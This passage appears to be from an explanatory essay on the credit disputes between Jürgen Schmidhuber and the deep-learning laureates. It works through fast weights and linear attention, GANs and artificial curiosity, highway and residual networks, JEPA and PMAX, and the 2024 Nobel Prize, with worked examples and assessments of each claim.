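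Schmidhuber's rival claim rests on a system he published in 1991. In it, a "slow" network learns by gradient descent to change the weights of a second, "fast" network while the input is still arriving. For each input the slow network produces two vectors, now called a key k and a value v. The system adds their outer product v ⊗ k, a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k, to the fast weights W. It later retrieves information by multiplying W by a query q:

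W ← W + v ⊗ k  
y = Wq

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, derived the connection by removing softmax from a Transformer's attention. The output is then each value multiplied by its raw score, added up over all words, and the sum can be rearranged:

y = Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The part in brackets on the right is the fast weight matrix W, so both systems give the same answer.

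A small example shows how much difference softmax makes. Suppose the system has stored the value (3, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 5) under the key (0, 1), and then receives the query (1, 0). Without softmax, the outer products of the two pairs add up to a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 5). Multiplying it by the query gives (3, 0), exactly the value stored under the matching key.

Softmax attention starts from the same scores, 1 for the matching key and 0 for the other. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is a weighted average of both values, about (2.19, 1.34), even though only one key matches.

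If the query is (10, 0), the fast weights return (30, 0), because their output grows in proportion to the query. The softmax weights become almost exactly 1 and 0, so attention returns (3, 0) to several decimal places. A model can therefore learn to put nearly all the softmax weight on one word or to spread it over several, and the output of attention is always an average of the stored values.

Fast weights and softmax attention also need different amounts of memory. The fast weight matrix stays the same size however long the text is, but it can hold only as many pairs without interference as a key has entries, which is two in this example. A third key would have to overlap with at least one of the others, so a query for one would also retrieve part of another's value. Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with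 the square of that length. Recent "linear" Transformers avoid the quadratic growth in computation by replacing softmax with a simpler function. Schlag and colleagues' proof of equivalence to fast weights, "apart from normalisation", applies to these linear Transformers.

Schmidhuber co-authored this result and so has an interest in it, but the derivation is short enough for a reader to check by hand. Ba and colleagues had also pointed out the link in 2016. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), another paper from Schmidhuber's group, credits them with showing that attention without normalisation is equivalent to his fast weights of the 1990s. Hinton was one of Ba's co-authors, so at least one laureate knew of the link three years before the award.

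The 1991 equations differ slightly even from linear Transformers. They pass the fast weights through an additional function after each update and use the input itself as the query. Schmidhuber's statement that Transformers with linearised attention "were first published in March 1991" is a reasonable description of their core operation. It would be wrong about standard Transformers, but he does not apply it to them, and he notes that these add a projection and softmax.

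Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that the 1991 system also had predecessors. Christoph von der Malsburg proposed rapidly changing connections in 1981, Hinton and David Plaut studied networks with fast and slow weights in 1987, and memories built from outer products go back at least to Karl Steinbuch in 1961. Schmidhuber's advance was to have one network learn by gradient descent what to write into another. If this counts as an invention despite the older parts, so does Bahdanau's learned way of choosing among source words.

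Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio did not cite the 1991 work, but they cited a more direct predecessor, a 2013 system by Schmidhuber's former student Alex Graves that generates handwriting from text. Graves's network uses a soft window that moves forward along the letters of the text as it writes. Bahdanau's system can draw on any part of the source sentence, which matters for translation because languages order their words differently. Schmidhuber was writing of "internal spotlights of attention" by 1993, so he also has a claim to the vocabulary. None of this contradicts ACM, which credited Bengio's group only with a form of attention.

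### Artificial curiosity and GANs

Schmidhuber's boldest claim is about generative adversarial networks (GANs). In his 2022 history, he wrote that GANs "were first published in 1990 in Munich under the moniker Artificial Curiosity", referring to his own work. ACM credited GANs to Bengio and his student Ian Goodfellow.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared their two networks to counterfeiters and the police. A generator G turns random numbers z into samples such as images. A discriminator D receives both generated samples and real ones, x, and estimates the probability that each is real. The two networks play a game over one quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

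V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E means the average over many samples. If D gives real images a probability of 0.9 and forgeries 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. As the forgeries improve, D becomes less certain. When D can do no better than assign 0.5 to every image, V falls to −log 4, about −1.39. "Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that this is the lowest value V can take when the discriminator is perfect, and that G reaches it only by reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity.

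The 1990 system also has two networks with opposed goals:

| | Artificial curiosity (1990) | GAN (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Network that produces outputs | A controller with random elements | A generator fed with random numbers |
| Opponent | A world model that predicts how the environment will react | A discriminator that predicts whether a sample is real |
| Training material for the opponent | The environment's reactions to the controller's outputs | Generated samples and real examples |
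| Goal of the network that produces outputs | Outcomes that the world model gets wrong | Samples that the discriminator takes for real |
| Use | Exploring an unfamiliar environment | Imitating a set of data |

A curious robot, for example, would try actions whose results it could not yet predict and would lose interest in them as its world model improved.

Schmidhuber (2019) argued that a GAN is a controller and a world model in the simplest possible environment. In each trial, the controller produces one output, such as an image, and the environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a given set and 0 if it does not. The world model only has to predict this 1 or 0, as a GAN's discriminator does, and the controller searches for images for which the prediction is wrong.

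For generated images the mathematics fits. The discriminator's error on a forgery is −log(1 − D(G(z))), and lowering V means making this error larger, so one network's loss is the other's gain, just as in 1990. (Goodfellow and his co-authors recommended a slightly different goal for the generator in practice, because this one gives it too weak a gradient early in training.)

The fit is poorer for real images. A generated photograph will almost never be identical to one in the set, so a world model that saw only the controller's outputs would soon learn to answer 0 every time. The discriminator avoids this because it is also trained on real examples, which push the generator towards realistic images. The 1990 scheme has no equivalent, because its world model learns from the results of the controller's own actions. GANs use Schmidhuber's adversarial principle with an important addition and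 for a different purpose. Calling them a "special case" is defensible as a description of the game between the networks, but someone who had read the 1990 work would still have had to invent the method for generating images.

The GAN authors' 2014 replies concern predictability minimization, a different method that Schmidhuber published in 1991–92. It trains a network to encode data in hidden neurons that are statistically independent of one another. A second network is trained to predict each of these neurons from the rest, while the first is trained to make them unpredictable.

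The preprint that Goodfellow and colleagues posted in June 2014 has 31 references, none of them to Schmidhuber. They submitted the paper to NIPS, where an anonymous reviewer asked how it related to predictability minimization (PM). The reviewer noted that a GAN turns independent random inputs into realistic data, while PM turns data into independent outputs, and asked whether the new method should be called "inverse PM". According to NIPS's published review file, Goodfellow and colleagues replied that GANs do not constrain how hidden neurons behave. They promised to accommodate the reviewer's citation requests and said that many other researchers had written to them with similar ones.

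In the published version of the paper, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues called predictability minimization the most relevant earlier work on competing networks, and gave three differences:

- Competition is the only thing that trains a GAN, whereas in predictability minimization it is an extra constraint on a network that is learning some other task.
- A GAN's generator hands a whole image or other large vector to its opponent, whereas the older method compares two single numbers.
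- GANs are a minimax game, in which one side raises a quantity that the other lowers, whereas predictability minimization is an ordinary optimisation problem.

Schmidhuber has disputed the point about minimax games, saying that the older method's encoding network maximises the same function that its predicting network minimises. If so, the older method is also a minimax game. Either way, GANs are a different method because they generate data, while the older method encodes it.

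The published paper still does not cite the 1990 work on curiosity, which Schmidhuber now considers the true origin of GANs. The authors could reasonably have missed the connection in 2014. The NIPS reviewer knew predictability minimization well enough to describe it in detail but did not mention artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber's own 2010 survey summarizes the 1990 idea as a controller whose reward is "proportional to the model's prediction errors", and a researcher trying to generate images would have had little reason to look there.

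## How the laureates and other researchers responded

In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors answered Schmidhuber's side on technical grounds. Hinton and LeCun have mostly replied in more general terms, and none of their best-known replies was an answer to the 2020 report:

| Date | Who replied | What he was answering |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | LeCun | Schmidhuber's critique of the *Nature* survey |
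| November 2016 | LeCun | No particular charge; he made a statement for a newspaper profile of Schmidhuber |
| April 2020 | Hinton | The Honda critique |
| July to September 2022 | LeCun | Schmidhuber's critique of LeCun's paper on autonomous machine intelligence |
| Spring 2026 | LeCun | Charges that he had failed to credit Schmidhuber for "world models" and for an architecture called JEPA |

No reply to the 2020 report from Bengio or ACM has come to light.

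### Hinton's single reply

Hinton answered the Honda critique on Reddit within days. He wrote that he would respond only once because a public debate would just encourage Schmidhuber, whom he accused of putting endless effort into discrediting perceived rivals. He addressed only the criticism about backpropagation, saying he had never claimed to have invented it. He had said the same before the Honda Prize dispute. Synced quoted his remark that he is a rare academic who feels he has received too much credit, which comes from an interview in a 2018 book by Martin Ford.

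Schmidhuber called the personal remarks an ad hominem attack. Hinton's post answered only one of the six misattributions Schmidhuber had listed in Honda's text. Hinton said more replies would only prolong the argument, and he may have been right, but his post did not show whether the other five points were wrong.

Hinton ended by asking whether Schmidhuber would like to set the record straight on who invented LSTM. The question implied that Schmidhuber was breaking his own rule by taking credit for the idea of his student Hochreiter, the first author of the 1997 LSTM paper. But Schmidhuber does credit Hochreiter. In *Five Months in Munich* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Andreas Maier describes a chronology in which Schmidhuber dates the key step to Hochreiter's thesis, submitted on 15 June 1991. The thesis proposed the connections with a weight of 1 on which the LSTM's memory cell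 relies.

### LeCun on ideas and working systems

LeCun has made much the same argument since 2015. He answered the critique of the *Nature* survey in general terms because he saw no point in going through it item by item. According to a Chinese-language report, *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, he said that many people had known of the chain rule or convolution without seeing how to use them for machine learning. He said a few had thought of training multi-stage systems with backward signals but had not put the idea into practice. He added that his 1987 thesis had connected backpropagation with the adjoint method, the control engineers' version of the backward calculation.

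LeCun's claim is too sweeping. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis contained computer code, Werbos used the method in 1974 to fit a forecasting model, and Fukushima built the Neocognitron and trained it. The claim is easier to defend if LeCun meant that none of these three trained a multilayer neural network by backpropagation in the 1970s.

LeCun was blunter in November 2016, when he told the New York Times that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and kept claiming credit he did not deserve, often by standing up at the end of other people's talks. Schmidhuber later replied that LeCun had not given a single example. LeCun's statement indeed gave none, but a well-known example followed within weeks at the NIPS conference, where Schmidhuber publicly raised with Goodfellow the similarity between GANs and his own earlier work. Analytics India Magazine reported that the community largely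 sided with Goodfellow. "Not the part of the community that counts!" Schmidhuber answered, and he pointed to his own peer-reviewed paper, which he said nobody had challenged. Peer review shows that a few referees found the argument fit to publish, and the lack of a published rebuttal is weak evidence that it is right, since researchers seldom write papers to refute a priority claim.

The longest exchange began in June 2022, when LeCun posted a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, on OpenReview, a site where researchers comment on one another's papers. It proposed machines that plan by using a world model to predict what will happen next. Schmidhuber responded in July that LeCun had rehashed work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it. In his answer, which DeSegur quotes in *The Eighty-Year Argument*, LeCun said he did not want "a sterile dispute" over the 160 references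 in Schmidhuber's response. He wrote that differentiable world models went back to early work in optimal control, and that Michael Jordan, Bernard Widrow, Paul Werbos and others had used neural networks to learn such models in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber. This reply was better than the one from 2015 because readers can check the names.

LeCun accused Schmidhuber of "flag-planting" in a ZDNET interview later that year, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He described a chain of work: having an idea, getting it to work on a toy problem and then on a real one, finding a theory that explains why it works, and deploying it. He said Schmidhuber wanted all the credit to go to whoever had the idea first.

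Schmidhuber replied that this was true "in no universe" and quoted his own rule, which also gives popularisers credit for popularising. LeCun had misstated the rule. But it has only two roles, inventor and populariser, and neither covers the middle of LeCun's chain. A researcher who gets an old architecture to read handwritten postcodes from real mail has not invented it, but has done far more than publicise it. Much of the work ACM praised is of this kind.

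LeCun also told ZDNET that he claimed no priority for most of the position paper. Schmidhuber answered that the paper lists "main original contributions" and that he had found earlier versions of them. LeCun's "most" allows for exceptions, but he did not defend the items on that list in the interview.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also found LeCun's ideas familiar. *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022) gives seven examples, quoting the two men side by side, to show that Marcus had already published LeCun's main points, most of them in a 2018 paper that LeCun had dismissed as "mostly wrong". Marcus had a grievance, because LeCun had just told ZDNET, wrongly, that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus sent ZDNET a list of his papers. *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* (Marcus, 2025) adds that LeCun rarely cites Ernest Davis, a specialist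 in common-sense reasoning in LeCun's own department at New York University. Marcus's examples mostly concern opinions about the limits of deep learning, so they don't help settle who invented what, but they suggest that LeCun also fails to credit researchers other than Schmidhuber.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) gives the official citation, which honours "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with neural networks. Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". Ciavarella's *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?* reproduces a post in which he wrote that the winners had republished methods by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing them, and had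 not credited the inventors even in later surveys. In March 2025, after Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025) announced a discussion of the winners' work, Schmidhuber repeated the charge on the same mailing list and called it the elephant in the room.

The charge is easiest to test for Hopfield. A Hopfield network stores patterns of +1s and −1s in the weights between its neurons and can restore a pattern from a damaged copy. To store a pattern s, it sets the weight between neurons i and j to the product sᵢsⱼ, and with several patterns it adds up the products. For the pattern (1, −1, 1), the weights are w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = 1 and w₂₃ = −1. If the network then receives the damaged copy (1, 1, 1), the second neuron's weighted inputs add up to −2, so it switches to −1, which restores the pattern.

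In 1982 Hopfield assigned every state of such a network an energy, a quantity borrowed from the physics of magnets:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ (over all pairs of neurons)

In the example, the energy drops from 1 to −3. Hopfield showed that the energy can never rise if the neurons update one at a time, so the network must settle. In 1972, Amari had already published a network that stores and recalls patterns with weights of this kind, and Schmidhuber objects to naming it after Hopfield. Amari has a strong claim to the network itself, but Hopfield added the energy argument, which made the subject attractive to physicists.

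Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of neural networks who believes he too preceded Hopfield, raised the matter on a computational neuroscience mailing list. The physicist Sara Solla told him that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper, which had 27,946 citations, and that he had been complaining about credit since the 1980s. Grossberg (2024) denied this. The citation count is good evidence that Hopfield's paper was influential, but it is irrelevant to who was first.

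In Hinton's case, the dispute was partly about what he had won the Nobel Prize for. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, thought the citation seemed to credit Hinton with inventing backpropagation. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024) replied that the prize was for the Boltzmann machine, and the Nobel press release supports this. A Boltzmann machine builds on Hopfield's energy function, but its neurons switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the energy, and it can have hidden neurons. Schmidhuber named Ivakhnenko and Amari, but Ivakhnenko's layered networks and Amari's 1972 network do not contain this method, so they are poor evidence that Hinton plagiarised the work that won him the prize.

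Missing citations alone also don't establish "plagiarism", which most readers take to mean knowingly passing off another person's work as one's own. An author may omit a paper because he has never heard of it, as Hinton says his group did in 1986.

Other researchers criticised Hinton's Nobel Prize more mildly. According to Marcus, even Stephen Hanson, who developed the stochastic delta rule and has long defended Hinton, agreed that the Nobel committee "didn't know" the history of neural networks very well. The technology writer Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, saw the row as a sign of a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation. By contrast, Andrew Ng, who says he was the first to call Hinton the "Godfather of Deep Learning", was delighted, and in *Nobel Prizes for AI!* (2024) he expected the recognition to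 be good for the whole field.

### The "who invented" notes of 2025–26

Schmidhuber has continued to publish notes on the origins of particular techniques. One that researchers discussed in October 2025 asks who invented deep residual learning. A residual layer adds its input x to whatever it computes:

y = f(x) + x

Because x passes through with a weight of 1, the design counters vanishing gradients in the same way as an LSTM's memory cell. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft made the design famous in December 2015 with ResNet. In May of that year Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber had published highway networks, which have two learned gates, T and C:

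y = T·f(x) + C·x

Maier points out that a highway layer becomes a residual layer when its gates are fully open. This is true of the general formula, but in the networks they trained, Srivastava and his co-authors set the carry gate C to 1 − T, where T is the transform gate, so the two gates could not both be fully open. Kaiming He and his colleagues cited highway networks but described them as concurrent work, which understates a lead of about seven months. Schmidhuber's group has a strong claim to credit because the two designs are so similar and highway networks came first.

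The note of 31 March 2026, "Who invented JEPA?", concerns the centrepiece of LeCun's 2022 paper. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network encodes an input x as a list of numbers, and another encodes a related input y, such as the next part of a video. A predictor P then tries to work out y's code from x's code. A simple version minimises the squared difference:

L = ‖code(y) − P(code(x))‖²

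The system never has to predict y's pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. LeCun's example is a self-driving car, which needs to predict the movements of other cars but not of every leaf on the roadside trees. The risk is "collapse". If both encoders output zero for every input, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing, so it needs an extra rule to keep the codes informative.

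Schmidhuber says that JEPA is "essentially identical" to predictability maximization (PMAX), which he and his student Daniel Prelinger developed in 1992. Like JEPA, PMAX trains two networks on related inputs so that one network's code is predictable from the other's, and it guards against collapse. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces part of his argument. The version he presents there as the simplest uses an autoencoder, which has to be able to rebuild its input from its code, and LeCun wanted to avoid exactly that. But the 1992 paper also discusses a version that only requires the codes to vary enough from one input to the next, which is much closer to JEPA. LeCun's proposal also allows an extra variable for information about y that x does not contain. "Essentially identical" is therefore too strong for the whole proposal, but the overlap is specific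 enough that LeCun should have cited the 1992 paper. DeSegur found no citation of it in four later JEPA papers either.

Schmidhuber also reports that Michal Valko praised the 1992 work and listed its similarities to later methods. Valko led the team behind BYOL, a 2020 method in which one network predicts another's code for a different view of the same image.

LeCun jokingly wrote in response that he had once written down f(x) = 0 in high school and had therefore invented everything, since every theory is a special case of it. Analytics India Magazine quoted him making the same comparison and adding that the difficult part is turning ideas into things that work and that Schmidhuber was "a bit extreme". The joke is an effective reply to claims that rest on vague resemblance, but not to the claim about PMAX, because Schmidhuber and Prelinger wrote down particular objectives and tested them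 on a stereo vision task.

LeCun had a better argument. According to notes by the blogger rajatkb, his response to Schmidhuber classed a 1992 system by Suzanna Becker and Hinton, one of the laureates, as a joint-embedding architecture. The system gave two networks the left-eye and right-eye views of a scene and trained them to produce codes that shared as much information as possible. The notes also say that it directly inspired PMAX, Schmidhuber's 1992 method. Schmidhuber knew the system well, since he reports that PMAX outperformed it on the stereo task.

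In April 2026, after a lecture at Brown University, LeCun faced the complaint that he had not credited Schmidhuber for world models. He replied on LinkedIn: "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen." He again traced the idea to control theory, cited a 1990 paper by Derrick Nguyen and Widrow as earlier than Schmidhuber's, and ended by remarking that "ideas are a dime a dozen". The dates DeSegur gives make it doubtful that Nguyen and Widrow's paper came first. Schmidhuber's technical report came out in February 1990 and their journal article in April, though they had presented related work at a conference in 1989. Schmidhuber also claims less than LeCun's answer implied. He says he was the first to use the term "world model" for a neural network that makes predictions.

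Despite their dispute, Schmidhuber, LeCun and Bengio all gave talks at a workshop on world models, according to aadimnepal's notes on the event, which list Schmidhuber's talk as being about the history of the subject.

In June 2026 Schmidhuber gathered his claims about 1991 into an essay, "Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom". David Ha, chief executive of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wrote the preface. He and Schmidhuber had written a paper on world models together in 2018, and in September 2026 the company made Schmidhuber its chief scientific advisor. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) endorses the credit he gives to Fukushima and Amari, and wrongly says he is "universally recognized" as the father of modern AI. Ha knows the work well, but he now has a business interest in Schmidhuber's reputation.

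Also in September, Schmidhuber (2026) claimed credit in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* for the first concrete algorithms for systems that improve their own way of improving. His 1987 diploma thesis used simulated evolution to produce better methods of simulated evolution. He acknowledges that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1966, but says Good had no concrete algorithms. Like LeCun, Schmidhuber gives a bare idea less credit than a worked-out method, but the two disagree about how far along LeCun's chain a researcher has to get to earn credit. There is no known reply from any laureate to the June essay or the September note.

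### How other researchers see it

Schmidhuber's supporters say that he is right about the historical record and should have shared the honours. Grossberg compared the popularisers of backpropagation to Voltaire, who made Newton's discoveries famous on the Continent but did not make them himself. Grossberg credits Werbos with the invention, though Schmidhuber wrote to Marcus that there was plenty of work before Werbos too. The case for giving Schmidhuber a share of the Turing Award does not depend on any of the disputed resemblances, because ACM cited progress in speech recognition and machine translation, and LSTM had been central to both.

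Many researchers reply that priority matters less than influence. They argue that if nobody who worked on GANs in 2014 had read about artificial curiosity, GANs would have appeared without it, and the credit should go to the people whose work changed what others did. Maier, who used AI to help write his article, makes a related point about Transformers. Whatever the 2017 Transformer has in common with the fast weights of 1991, he writes, the team behind it found a combination of components that trained well on real text and suited the available hardware. He adds that computing in 1991 was far too expensive for Schmidhuber to have done the same. He concludes that the later engineers deserve credit for scaling and extending the methods but should cite the earlier work.

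The objection that the earlier work did not influence the later work is strong for GANs but weak for some of the other cases. Highway networks were in print and cited when ResNet appeared, and Bahdanau's team knew Graves's handwriting system. In another case, Ha said at a Tokyo symposium in October 2026 that he had searched the older literature while working on a car-racing program and found Schmidhuber's papers of 1990 to 2015 (Sakana AI, 2026). He took from them the division of an agent into a controller and a world model. Even where there was no influence, an author who learns of an earlier method can still cite it.

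Others think that Schmidhuber weakens good claims by adding poor ones. In an online discussion of his note *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), a commenter called his arguments about GANs and attention "tenuous" but thought that his group's work on gradient flow had laid the foundation for modern deep learning. The commenter wrote that Schmidhuber would have a much better reputation, and probably a Turing Award, if he had concentrated on that work. This is one anonymous opinion, but complaints about his manner are common. Researchers joke about being "schmidhubered" when he challenges the originality of their work, and some treat it as a rite of passage. The joke makes it easy to dismiss his claims without reading the old papers, even good claims like the one about Fukushima's rectified linear units.

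In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog cite the Honda dispute as one of several conflicts that the machine-learning community lacks common ground to resolve. They reviewed more than 40 works on the field's history and found that practitioners' personal accounts tend to overemphasize the history they took part in. They propose dedicated research that follows historians' standards. This would help with the Honda dispute because most of the people who know the old papers best also have a stake in who gets the credit.
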